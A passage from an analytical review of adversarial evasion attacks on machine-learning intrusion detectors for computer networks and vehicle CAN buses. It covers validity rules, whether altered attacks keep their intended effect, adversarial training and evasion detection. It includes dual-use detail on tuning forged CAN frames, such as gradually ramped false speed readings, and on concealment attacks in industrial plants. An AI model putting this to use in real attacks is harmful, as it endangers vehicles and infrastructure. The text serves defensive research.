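Recent papers still handle validity in incompatible ways. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) applies five attacks to UNSW-NB15 without any validity rules, though it acknowledges that records that break the relations match no real flow. Nassiri and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also omit protocol rules, but present the results only as a weakness of the model. *Robust Semi-Supervised Temporal Intrusion Detection for Adversarial Cloud Networks* (2026) adjusts altered records to fit rules about packet and byte counts, then discards those that remain invalid.

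These results can't be compared directly, and researchers often can't repeat each other's validity checks. *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) describes families of rules for four datasets, including NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, but doesn't list the exact rules for each dataset.

A decisive experiment would start with one set of validity rules, published as a program that anyone can run. Researchers would first run it on genuine traffic to measure how much it wrongly rejects. They would then attack the same detector in three ways with the same budget: without rules, without rules but with invalid results filtered out afterwards, and with the rules built into the search. The success rate would be the share of all previously detected attack flows that the detector now labels benign. The gap between the first and third rates would measure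 the protection that the rules provide, and the gap between the second and third would show how much filtering overstates that protection.

The third result depends on how strong the attack is, so the experiment would need several strong attacks that follow the rules. The rules would probably be a real obstacle if all of these attacks did far worse than the attack without rules, but not if even one did nearly as well.

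The traffic should also be recent. An attack that succeeds on NSL-KDD by switching the service to IRC is weak evidence about modern networks. CAN detectors would need their own version of the test, because valid frames hid most of some attacks in the ROAD experiments but far fewer in the ReCAN experiments. The two sets of experiments also used different detectors and attacks.

Finally, a real receiver should check the examples that pass the rules. Ben-Tov and colleagues ran a similar check on 11 real phishing pages, trying to edit each one by hand to match the altered record. They succeeded for up to about 55% of the pages, and the edited pages evaded the detector. Adding the learned denial constraints to the attack did no better than changing as few columns as possible, because the rules had missed some subtle relations between the links on a page. For network traffic, the equivalent would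 be to send the altered packets to a working server and record which ones it accepts.

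## Does an accepted message still do what the attacker intended?

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h. An attacker has silenced the ECU that reports the speed and sends frames that report 90 km/h instead. The detector predicts each speed from earlier frames and raises an alarm when the squared error exceeds 25. An evasion algorithm lowers the forged speed until the alarm stops, at 55 km/h. The frame is well-formed and the receiver accepts it, but the false reading is 5 km/h too high instead of 40.

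This follows from how the algorithm works. If $x$ is the forged value and $\hat{x}$ the predicted one, the anomaly score and its slope are

$$e = (x-\hat{x})^2, \qquad \frac{de}{dx} = 2(x-\hat{x}).$$

Stepping against the slope moves $x$ towards the prediction $\hat{x}$, which is roughly what the genuine ECU would have sent. With an alarm threshold of $\theta$, a value can evade this detector only if it lies within $\sqrt{\theta}$ of the prediction, so a large, sudden error can't evade it.

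A gradual attack might still work, because the forged frames become part of the history the detector uses to predict the next value. If the detector expects the last value to repeat, the attacker can report a speed of 55, then 60, and reach 90 in eight frames. Detectors that have learned how speeds normally change are harder to mislead this way. An attack on a classifier follows the gradient towards whatever the classifier labels normal, which may be far from any genuine value, so the attack may or may not keep its intended effect.

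Researchers disagree about how thoroughly an evasion test must check that the attack still works. Some freeze the fields they believe carry the attack and assume that changing the other fields won't break it. Others count an attack as preserved only if they have observed its effect.

### Three outcomes on the ReCAN data

Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, extended the ReCAN experiments on masked signals. They plotted some of the altered signals beside the values the attack was meant to send and the values the car would have sent without the attack, and three outcomes recurred.

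| Outcome | The altered signal | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evades and keeps its aim | Achieves the original goal without abrupt changes | Replayed data, altered with DeepFool |
| Evades but loses its aim | Is almost identical to genuine traffic | Gradual change, altered with Euclidean BIM |
| Fails | Still raises alarms for some or all frames | The same gradual change, altered with DeepFool |

The last two examples start from the same attack on the same identifier and use the same surrogate. Euclidean BIM found frames that evaded the detector but would have had almost no effect, while DeepFool found no evasive frame in the whole sequence.

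Longari and colleagues saw the second outcome repeatedly in attacks that change one signal gradually and replay the rest of the frame. The replayed signals imply what value the changed signal should have, and following the gradient moves it back to that value.

Some of the largest drops in detection may therefore be the weakest evidence of a successful attack. An attacker with full knowledge of a short predictor used Euclidean BIM to cut its detection of gradual-change attacks from 63% to 17%. But the altered attacks often closely resembled attack-free frames, so an unknown number of them no longer had their intended effect.

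The comparison is qualitative and rests on six example plots. The paper doesn't report how many sequences had each outcome. The first two outcomes are also hard to separate, because attacks that preserved the attacker's intent tended to stay close to normal traffic as well. The intent itself is sometimes vague. The gradual attack moves a signal to a random value, and the researchers didn't know what the signals controlled. They also had no test vehicle, so they couldn't observe how a car would react. They leave a fuller evaluation of preserved intent to future work.

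Their results on the Car-Hacking dataset are more informative here, because those attack frames were sent to a real car. In one attack, the frames report a false engine speed. DeepFool, applied to a simple autoencoder that reads one frame at a time, lowered detection from 100% to 15%. The largest change in each frame averaged less than 0.5% of a signal's range. A forged engine speed changed by so little would probably still have its intended effect.

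But CANdito caught all of these altered frames. Detection by the four predictors also fell to 15%. Such close agreement suggests the attack exploited a quirk of the data, perhaps that the spoofed frames are nearly all alike.

### What the ROAD figures leave open

Hossain and Moriano state that their limits on ROAD, at most 5 per byte, "do not guarantee semantic invariance", or unchanged meaning.

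This could affect the most striking result, the attack that reports the reversing light as on. If the light's flag is the lowest bit of its byte and the perturbation adds a random whole number from −5 to 5, the 6 odd changes out of 11 possible changes would flip the flag. The frame would then correctly report the light as off, so "normal" would be the right label. The detectors' missed-attack rates of up to 95% would still count such frames as missed attacks when the detectors label them "normal".

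If the flag sits higher in the byte, small changes may flip it much less often. This would be easy to check by decoding the flag in each altered frame and counting only the frames that still give the false report. *CANShield* (2022), which describes a detector for decoded signals, mentions that ROAD's creators have released a signal-level version of the dataset.

### Freezing the columns that carry an attack

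Network researchers often try to preserve an attack by leaving its functional features unchanged. These are the columns of a flow record that they believe describe what the attack does. Lin, Shi and Xue (2018) did this in *IDSGAN* with the NSL-KDD dataset, whose 41 columns fall into four groups.

| Attack | Single connection | Content | Last two seconds | Last 100 connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
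| Scanning | Frozen | Free | Frozen | Frozen |
| Denial of service | Frozen | Free | Frozen | Free |
| Gaining administrator rights | Frozen | Frozen | Free | Free |
| Remote break-in | Frozen | Frozen | Free | Free |

The method is a generative adversarial network. One network, the generator, takes an attack record and nine random numbers and fills in new values for the free columns. A second network, the surrogate, learns to imitate the detector from the detector's labels. The generator then trains against the surrogate.

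Seven detectors caught between 73% and 85% of the original denial-of-service records, but at most 1.56% of the altered ones. Detection of the last two kinds of attack also fell almost to zero, but the detectors had caught only 0.6% to 13% of the original records, so this drop is weak evidence that the alterations helped them evade detection.

Lin and colleagues then froze 12 more randomly chosen columns of the denial-of-service records. Detection recovered to 71% for a nearest-neighbour detector and 48% for a neural network, but stayed at 0.6% for naive Bayes, a simple probability model. The evasion rate therefore depends heavily on which columns the researcher considers functional. If the attack needs some of those 12, the original result was far too favourable to the attacker.

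#### Why a frozen column is weak evidence

Lin and colleagues took their list of functional features from a framework that Lee and Stolfo published in 2000 for building detection features, and *Using EBGAN for Anomaly Intrusion Detection* (2022) uses the same list. *SIGMA* (2019) chose its functional features through a statistical analysis of the dataset. Neither method involves running attacks with and without each feature. Statistics can show which features distinguish an attack from normal traffic, but an attack may also depend on features that normal traffic shares. For example, a flood of requests to a website needs an open web port, which ordinary visits also need.

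The categories are also broad. Denial of service includes both floods and attacks like Slowloris that send very little traffic, and the same list of columns has to cover both.

Freezing only some columns can also make a record contradict itself. Suppose a flood makes 200 connections to one server within two seconds, and all of them fail. The failure rate over the last two seconds is 100%, and IDSGAN freezes that column. The last 100 connections to the server belong to the same flood, so their failure rate must also be 100%. But IDSGAN leaves that column free, so the generator could set it to 20%. The record would then describe an impossible flood, even though every supposedly functional feature is unchanged.

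A 2021 review, *Adversarial Machine Learning In Network Intrusion Detection Domain*, found no formal criteria for validating altered flows. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't apply IDSGAN to raw traffic. *Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) lists several programs that could replay altered traffic, but leaves experiments on real networks to future work.

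### Running the altered attack

Converting an adversarial example into packets can undo its perturbation. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) describes FGSM examples that clearly changed the detector's score while they were numbers in memory. After the researchers saved them as packet files and read them back, the scores returned almost to their original malicious level. The gradual ReCAN attacks on the CAN bus had the opposite problem, since they often evaded detection but lost their effect.

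Replaying packets in a test network is a stronger check, though how strong depends on the replay. *NetGuise* (2026) disguises one application's traffic as another's to get past a censor's classifiers. Its altered flows, along with unaltered flows as a control, were replayed through a software test network with real packet processing. The evasion rate after replay was 80.1%, and all the flows obeyed the protocol. However, the replay program, tcpreplay, sends recorded packets whether or not a working application answers them. The test therefore shows that a network can carry the flows and that they still fool the classifiers, but the disguised application may no longer work for its user.

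Han and colleagues came closer to testing the attack itself by using replays to compare the original and altered attacks on three indicators: effect, malicious behaviour and duration. They gave effect more weight than behaviour, and allowed duration to increase only within the attacker's budget. They had to define different indicators for each attack, which they call "straightforward but tedious". This tedium probably explains why so many studies freeze columns instead.

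### Concealing an attack that happens elsewhere

An attacker can sometimes make data look normal and still achieve their goal. In a factory or water plant, an attacker might use a pump to overfill a tank and alter the sensor readings only to hide it. The tank still overflows even if the altered readings look completely normal.

Erba, Taormina and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems*, studied this kind of attack on detectors that learn how a plant's sensor readings normally relate to one another and raise an alarm when they can't reconstruct the current readings. Replaying old, normal readings, which researchers had commonly assumed would hide an attack very well, worked badly unless the attacker could alter at least 95% of the features. Below that threshold, replay produced more alarms than leaving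 the readings alone.

For example, suppose a tank with a base of one square metre takes in 10 litres of water per second and lets out 4. Its level should rise by 6 millimetres per second. If the attacker replays an old, steady level reading but can't alter the two flow readings, the level no longer matches the flows. Before the replay it did match them, even if it was unusually high.

Erba and colleagues therefore designed two attacks that alter only some of the sensors and choose values that fit the learned relations among all of them. The black-box version worked against three types of neural network, and they ran the attacks in real time on a physical industrial testbed. Limiting which sensors the attacker could alter made the simple method fail, but a better method still worked, much as happened with validity rules on flow records.

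The same distinction applies in a car. If the attacker wants the dashboard to show a false speed, returning the signal to normal ends the attack. If they are attacking the car through another message and forging the speed only to hide it, a normal-looking speed is what they need. An evasion study has to specify which case it is testing so that readers can judge whether the attack still works.

### When the aim is a false alarm

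An attacker may want the detector to flag harmless frames, either to wear out the people who read the alarms or to trigger an automatic response. These frames only have to be well-formed enough to reach the detector, and no ECU has to act on them.

A 2024 experiment on the Car-Hacking dataset tested both directions with the usual mask, which lets only the data bytes change. The targets were a neural network and MTH-IDS, a layered detector that combines decision trees, clustering and further classifiers. The experimenters computed perturbations on a surrogate, without access to either target. These are the results for FGSM on 587,521 attack frames and 988,871 normal ones.

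| Detector | Largest change per byte | Attack frames missed | Normal frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | None | 0% | 15% |
| Neural network | 1 | 100% | 15% |
| Neural network | 10 | 100% | 31% |
| MTH-IDS | None | 0% | 23% |
| MTH-IDS | 1 | 0% | 39% |
| MTH-IDS | 10 | 0% | 75% |

In the published summary, the F1 score falls from 95% to 38% for the neural network and from 97% to 79% for MTH-IDS. But the 97% comes from a different set of frames. On the frames used in the attack, MTH-IDS scored 88% beforehand.

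All the attack frames belonged to a denial-of-service flood, which blocks the bus by repeatedly sending frames with a very low identifier. This doesn't depend on the data bytes, and the mask kept the identifier fixed. The altered frames would therefore still block the bus if sent at the original rate, so a simple format mask preserves the attack's effect in this case.

MTH-IDS missed none of these flood frames, partly because its decision trees recognise them mainly by their identifier, the one thing the attacker had to keep. When the experimenters changed the identifier to 2, which still has very high priority, the frames got past the trees, but a later layer caught them. The experiment didn't include evasion by spoofed speeds or gears, because an attacker would first have to inject those frames and watch what the car did.

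#### Opposite results on ROAD

Hossain and Moriano found the reverse pattern on ROAD, with many missed attacks and few false alarms. The detectors flagged at most 1.8% of the altered normal frames. Hossain and Moriano conclude that the detectors resist false alarms and that the neural network resists them best, although the neural network produced that highest rate, on the coolant recording.

The two studies also differ on which attack methods worked. On ROAD, PGD did nearly all the damage, while in the 2024 experiment the standard form of PGD had no effect at either budget and BIM worked about as well as FGSM. PGD and BIM are nearly the same method and both teams used the same software library, so some of the difference may come from code settings rather than the cars or detectors.

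A rate of 1.8% may also be less reassuring than it sounds, because the attacker can keep trying. If the errors are spread evenly, about one altered frame in 56 causes an alarm, which is nearly two alarms a second for a message that an ECU sends 100 times a second. But repeated attempts work against an attacker who wants to evade detection, because a single alarm in a long sequence can expose them.

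#### Is the alarm false?

Changing a normal frame within a budget of 10 may make it harmful. For example, adding 10 to the high byte of a two-byte speed raises the speed by 25.6 km/h if one unit is 0.01 km/h, so an alarm would be correct. We therefore can't treat the 75% figure for MTH-IDS as an error rate on harmless frames without checking the values in the altered frames.

An attacker who only wants an alarm hardly needs adversarial examples, because any crude attack will trigger one. The perturbation matters if the attacker wants the defender to investigate and find nothing wrong. The harm depends on the response. A false alarm that is only logged wastes someone's time, but one that makes the car disable a function lets the attacker cause a physical effect without sending a harmful frame.

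### How to measure what is left

The simplest measure of how far an attack has changed is the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ. An earlier paper by some of the ReCAN team used it, and Longari and colleagues now object that it doesn't capture a change in meaning. They measure changes in signal values instead. For each malicious frame they take the largest change to any signal, as a fraction of that signal's range, and then average over all the frames:

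$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - \tilde{x}_i \rVert_\infty ,$$

where $x_i$ is the original attack frame and $\tilde{x}_i$ the altered one.

This is better, but it ignores direction. A more direct measure would compare the error that remains with the error the attacker intended:

$$r = \frac{\tilde{x} - g}{x - g},$$

where $g$ is the genuine value. An $r$ of 1 means that the full error survives, and 0 means that the frame now tells the truth. In the example of the forged speed, $g$ is 50 km/h and $x$ is 90. If one byte holds the speed, four possible alterations compare as follows.

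| Altered speed | Bits changed | Change in km/h | Intended error that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1 | 2 | 95% |
| 26 | 1 | 64 | −60% |
| 54 | 4 | 36 | 10% |
| 126 | 2 | 36 | 190% |

The first two rows have the same distance in bits, but one preserves the attack and the other makes the speed too low instead of too high. The last two have the same distance in km/h, but one nearly cancels the attack and the other strengthens it. Researchers could compute $r$ for every altered ReCAN sequence from data they already have, at least for the masquerade attacks, where each replaced frame's genuine value is known.

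But $r$ describes only the message, not how the car responds to it. If a warning sounds above 80 km/h, a forged speed of 88 km/h triggers it and a forged speed of 54 km/h does not, so halving the error may remove all of its effect or none. A flag has only two values, so a forged change to it either survives in full or disappears.

ROAD can partly link messages to behaviour because its recordings contain the vehicle's response as well as the injected frames, as *CANShield* points out. But they cover only the original attacks, several of which set a signal to its maximum. They can't show how the car would have reacted to a value halfway between normal and extreme, which an evasion algorithm is likely to produce.

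### Testing on a real target

To find out whether an accepted message still does what the attacker intended, researchers would have to record the detector's output and the message's effect on the target in the same run. That requires a live CAN bus or, for network attacks, a working server in a closed test network.

Researchers would first decide what counts as success, for example that the dashboard shows at least half the intended error for one second, or that a server's response time doubles. They would then run three tests under the same conditions: genuine traffic to measure how often the effect occurs by chance, the original attack to check that the setup can produce the effect, and the altered attack. The main result would be the share of altered attacks that succeed without raising an alarm, out of all attacks that worked and raised an alarm before alteration.

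If that share were close to the ordinary evasion rate, freezing fields would be a good enough substitute for a live test, and researchers could keep using recorded data. If it were far lower, as the gradual attacks on ReCAN suggest it might be, many published evasion rates would overstate the danger. The share will probably differ between attacks. It should stay close to the evasion rate for a flood that depends only on its identifier, but could fall almost to zero when a forged speed has to evade a good predictor.

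## Should defenders train and test on valid examples only?

Defenders use adversarial examples to measure how easily an attacker could fool a detector, and also to make the detector harder to fool. The second use is adversarial training. In its standard form, it solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner part attacks the current detector by searching, for each training example, for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most. The outer part then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the detector labels the altered examples correctly, and training alternates between the two. The disagreement is about whether $S$, the set of permitted perturbations, should contain every change within the budget or only changes that leave a valid message.

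### Reasons to use only valid examples

The main argument for using only valid examples is that defenders should focus on threats that can occur. In *How to Train your Antivirus*, Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) point out that adversarial training makes a model resist only the kinds of change it trained on. It can also lower accuracy on unaltered inputs and weaken the model against other attacks. A defender who trains on impossible inputs may accept these drawbacks without any benefit. The researchers therefore recommend training on the full range of attacks that are possible on real objects, and perhaps on nothing else.

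In one study, the detector is part of a commercial antivirus product and classifies reports of what a program did when it ran in an isolated test environment. The attack learns by trial and error how to make a malicious program evade the detector, using only a fixed list of changes that keep the program working. After several rounds of attacking and retraining the detector, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to about 0%. This result covers only the changes on the list, and an attacker who uses a different kind of change might still get through.

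### Reasons to use unrestricted examples

Unrestricted examples are much faster and easier to generate. Dyrmishi and colleagues timed several attacks in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. On botnet records, the unrestricted attack PGD took 0.12 seconds per example, while FENCE, which keeps related columns consistent, took 0.95 seconds. On Windows malware, PGD took 0.002 seconds, while an attack that edits program files and checks that they still run took 45.3 seconds. PGD is also available in software libraries, whereas a constrained attack needs a domain expert to write its rules.

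Unrestricted examples also cover more ground. If $V$ is the set of valid perturbations within $S$, then

$$\max_{\delta \in V} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Because $S$ contains every valid attack within the budget, a certificate that no change in $S$ alters the label protects against all of them, and the defender doesn't have to write down the validity rules.

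Ordinary adversarial training doesn't provide such a proof. It lowers the loss at the points its attack found, but other points in $S$ may still fool the detector. Suppose the attack keeps raising a flow's mean packet size to 700 bytes without changing its packet count of 10 or its total of 5,000 bytes. The detector could learn to flag records whose mean doesn't match their total. It would then catch these examples but might still miss a flow with 10 packets, 7,000 bytes and a mean of 700, even if that flow is also within the budget.

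The inference also fails for changes larger than the budget, even with a robustness certificate. An attacker who sends real traffic wants the attack to work and doesn't need to keep the change in the scaled feature values below $\varepsilon$.

### Text, botnets and malware

Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether unrealistic examples, which take less compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic attacks. They hardened each model with either unrealistic or realistic examples, then attacked it with a realistic method. The table shows robust accuracy, the share of altered examples that the model still classified correctly.

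| Task and realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic examples | Realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, synonyms | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets, synonyms | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| News topics, synonyms | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Neris botnet, FENCE | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Virut botnet, FENCE | 70.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware, edited files | 76.3% | 76.8% | 95.2% |

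For text, training on the unrealistic examples, which contained misspelled words such as "pKorly" for "poorly", gave partial protection. For botnets, training on PGD examples protected the detector completely, although none of the examples obeyed the rules. For malware, training on unrealistic examples made almost no difference.

Training the malware detector on examples from the genetic search MoEvA2, all of which satisfied the written rules for the columns, gave a robust accuracy of 75.8%, slightly lower than with no hardening. Only training on the edited malware files helped. This counts against the middle position, that examples need only satisfy relations between fields. Increasing the number of unrealistic examples from 1,500 to 6,000 barely changed the malware result, and training on four times as many misspelled texts never worked as well as training on texts with synonyms swapped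 in.

#### Why the results differ

Dyrmishi and colleagues attribute the differences to how closely the unrealistic examples resemble the realistic ones. They measured how similar the directions were in which the two attacks moved an example, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The average was between 0.88 and 0.97 for the botnets but 0.39 for malware. PGD and FENCE also made their largest change to the same botnet column, the bytes sent from port 443.

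They also measured how far each attack moved an example, relative to the nearest correctly classified example of the class the attacker wanted. For malware, the average was 0.02 for PGD and 42.26 for the edited files. The realistic attack worked far outside the region that PGD explored, so its success doesn't contradict the inequality above.

Their explanation works less well for text. Misspellings and synonyms moved film reviews in nearly the same direction (0.89) and by similar distances, yet the protection was only partial. For the Neris botnet, the direction score was similar (0.88) and the distances differed more, yet the protection was complete. The team also found that the misspelled examples were bunched together while the synonym examples covered a wider area, which may better explain the partial protection.

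The botnet result is encouraging for network detectors but narrow. FENCE changes flow records, so on the strict view it isn't a realistic attack. It also concentrated its changes on very few columns, which may have made it easy to defend against. Robust accuracy counts only attacks, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%.

### Tests with and without rules

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *TabularBench*, compared more than 200 neural networks on five datasets, including the CTU-13 botnet data with its 360 rules. Their main attack first runs a quick gradient search that repairs rule violations, then runs MoEvA2 on the examples where that search fails. They also ran an attack that ignores the rules. These are some of the botnet results, given as the share of botnet records still detected.

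| Network and training | No attack | Attack ignoring the rules | Attack within the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabNet, ordinary | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0% |
| VIME, ordinary | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| RLN, ordinary | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| STG, ordinary | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| VIME, adversarial | 95.1% | 94.2% | 94.0% |

The attack with fewer restrictions does worse because the scoring treats an invalid example as a failed attack and restores the original record. An attack that ignores 360 rules produces almost no valid examples, so the detector appears unaffected. A defender who relied on this test would rank TabNet above STG, although TabNet missed every botnet record when the attack followed the rules.

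The last row shows that adversarial training can work very well on flow records, but it didn't help every model. TabNet detected only 0.2% of botnet records after adversarial training, even before an attack.

Later benchmarks have moved away from network traffic. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) tested networks that classify a new row by comparing it with labelled example rows supplied with it. They left out the botnet data because its 756 columns exceed the models' limit of 500. On loan applications, two such models had robust accuracies of 8.5% and 10.2% under attacks that obeyed the data's rules, against 52.6% for the best specialised network. Replacing some of the example rows with adversarial ones raised one result from 9.9% to 41.2% without changing any weights, but an adversarially trained specialised network reached 81.5%.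 *TabAttackBench* (2025) scores attacks on both success and how noticeable their changes are, but noticeability matters less for flow records that no person reads.

#### Counting invalid examples as successes

An unrestricted test overstates a detector's vulnerability if it counts impossible records as successful attacks. Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) used such a test to compare three detectors in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. A random forest was 99.98% accurate on unaltered traffic but lost 73 percentage points at a budget of 0.01, while a convolutional network kept 95.5% accuracy. They recommend convolutional networks to defenders based on these results.

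Raj and colleagues set their budget in units of each column's standard deviation. If packet counts had a standard deviation of 50, the smallest budget would allow a change of half a packet. A change that small might push a count across one of the forest's thresholds, but rounding to whole packets would restore the original count. The forest may be the weaker detector, but this test can't establish that. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that changes to columns may not correspond to possible packets, yet their recommendation to defenders depends on those changes.

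Nassiri and colleagues report such results better. Their attack could also change every column, but they call the outcome a "model-space vulnerability" and say it doesn't show that anyone could send the traffic. They also compared each attack with random noise of the same size. On the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, the attack on one model, TabICL, beat noise by 35 percentage points at the smallest budget but by less than one point at the largest. Most of its success at the largest budget was therefore due to the model's sensitivity to almost any disturbance.

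An unrestricted test with that label is still useful because it can expose a fragile model with little effort. A defender can then check whether valid traffic can trigger the weakness.

### Checking validity before the model

A defender can also put a filter in front of the detector to reject messages that break a rule. In an invented example, identifier 0x102 always carries four bytes, including a speed, and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. Each of the filter's checks catches a forged frame that the previous one lets through.

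| Check | Frame it catches | Frame it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Strict parsing | A DLC of 12 | Identifier 0x103, which no ECU uses |
| Known identifiers and lengths | Identifier 0x103, or 0x102 with two bytes | 0x102 with a speed of 400 km/h |
| Signal ranges | 400 km/h | A sudden jump from 50 to 90 km/h |
| Relations | The sudden jump, or a wrong checksum | 51 km/h with a correct checksum |

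The last frame is false but breaks no rule. A tighter rule relating the sensor readings might catch it, but real sensors disagree slightly, so a rule that allowed no difference would reject genuine frames. Forged flags are even harder to catch because both values are legal. A reversing light, for example, can be on or off, and only a relation with another signal, such as the selected gear, could expose a forged value.

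How much a filter removes depends on the attack. When Dyrmishi and colleagues ran their altered texts through a proofreading service, it caught 87.4% of the successful misspelled examples but only 7.3% of the synonym examples. An attacker who knows about the filter would use synonyms. Similarly, the ROAD perturbations that changed only data bytes would pass any filter that checks just identifiers and lengths against a list.

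On a vehicle bus, the filter also has to raise an alarm when it discards a frame. Discarding the frame protects the model, but it doesn't protect the car because every ECU receives the frame at the same time as the detector.

For network traffic, the filter should run before the program that makes flow records. The fields in a record computed from real packets always agree arithmetically, so checking finished records would mostly catch software faults or tampering. Checking packets can remove those that the receiver would drop anyway, so an attacker can't use them to disguise the record.

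If a good filter keeps most invalid examples from reaching the model, defenders have more reason to use valid ones. Training on invalid examples is then worthwhile only if it also helps against valid attacks, as it did in the botnet case.

### Detecting the attempt to evade

*Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani, Linköping University, 2025) describes Maverick, a system for CAN detectors that combine many decision trees. Maverick looks for signs of evasion inside the detector instead of in the message. A message ends up at one leaf in each tree, so a detector with 254 trees gives a list of 254 leaf numbers. Adversarial examples tend to produce unusual lists, even when the detector labels them "normal".

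An earlier method, OC-Score, compares each list with all the lists from correctly classified training messages and counts the trees on which they differ. This is accurate but slow. Maverick instead trains an autoencoder on those lists and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of evasion.

| Dataset | Maverick's accuracy | False-positive rate | Maverick's time per message | OC-Score's time |
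|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IoV-2024 (2019 Ford) | 1.000 | 0.000 | 74 µs | 6,299 µs |
| HCRL-CAN-FD (2021 Genesis G80) | 0.999 | 0.001 | 56 µs | 31,539 µs |

A fast CAN bus can carry about 8,929 messages a second, or one every 112 microseconds, which is slow enough for Maverick but too fast for OC-Score. But the researchers measured these times on a laptop with an Intel Core i7 processor, and a vehicle's processor may well be slower. Maverick also predicts what kind of attack the message was before it was altered, with 93% accuracy on the Ford data and 100% on the Genesis data.

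The adversarial examples in these tests targeted the trees, not Maverick. An attacker who knew about Maverick could look for messages that fool the trees and also produce an ordinary list of leaves. This attacker would not need to corrupt Maverick's training data or tamper with the autoencoder, which are the attacks Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani discuss. Simonetto and colleagues consider adversarial training the only reliable defence because attackers have defeated other defences by adapting to them.

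### False alarms in vehicles

Even very low false-positive rates matter on a CAN bus. At 8,929 messages a second, Maverick's false-positive rate of 0.001 would mean about nine false alarms a second. The rate of 0.000 is rounded, so it could mean up to about four a second. One false alarm a day on a fully loaded bus would require a false-positive rate of about one in 770 million. Vehicle software can reduce the number of alarms it reports by grouping or filtering them, but this may delay the response to a real attack.

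Adversarial training can add to this problem. On the phishing data in *TabularBench*, it raised the STG network's robust accuracy from 58% to 90%, but the published precision and recall imply that the share of legitimate sites the network flagged also rose, from about 9% to 22%. That error rate would make a vehicle detector useless. On the botnet data, the same network kept a precision of about 99% after adversarial training, so the increase isn't inevitable.

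Extra synthetic training data made the botnet results much worse. One STG network trained on adversarial and synthetic examples reached 98.3% robust accuracy, the highest for that type of network, but only 1.3% of its alarms were correct. By the same kind of calculation, it flagged about 57% of normal records, compared with about 11% when it was trained with the synthetic data but without adversarial training. A defender who ranked these detectors by robust accuracy alone would have picked the one that flagged the most normal records.

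Training on FENCE's valid records lowered the Virut detector's AUC from 0.80 to 0.72, while training on PGD's invalid records lowered it only to 0.79. At least for that botnet, this goes against the argument that invalid examples do the most harm to ordinary performance.

Adversarial training can also teach a CAN detector to raise alarms on normal traffic. If a perturbation flips the reversing-light flag back to its genuine value, the frame is no longer an attack, but training still labels it as one. A format check can't catch this, so the defender has to decode the signal and remove examples that no longer carry a false value.

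### Comparing the two kinds of training fairly

To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to train four copies of the same detector: one without adversarial examples, one with unrestricted examples, one with records or frames that obey the rules, and one with traffic that still carries out the attack. Each copy should get the same computing time. Dyrmishi and colleagues instead gave each method the same number of examples, which ignores the main advantage of the faster methods, that they can generate more examples in the same time.

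They would then set each detector's alarm threshold so that all of them raise the same number of false alarms on recent, genuine traffic. Otherwise, a detector could score better just by flagging more traffic of every kind. The final attacks should use real packets or frames, be adapted to each detector, and include some methods that none of the detectors trained on. Running everything twice, with and without a validity filter, would also help.

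If the detector trained on unrestricted examples did as well as the others, defenders could skip writing rules and generating traffic. If it did well on botnets but badly on CAN frames, the choice would depend on the system, much as it did across text, botnets and malware. If the detector trained on real attack traffic did clearly better, generating that traffic would be worth the effort, especially if the advantage held against attacks missing from the training data.
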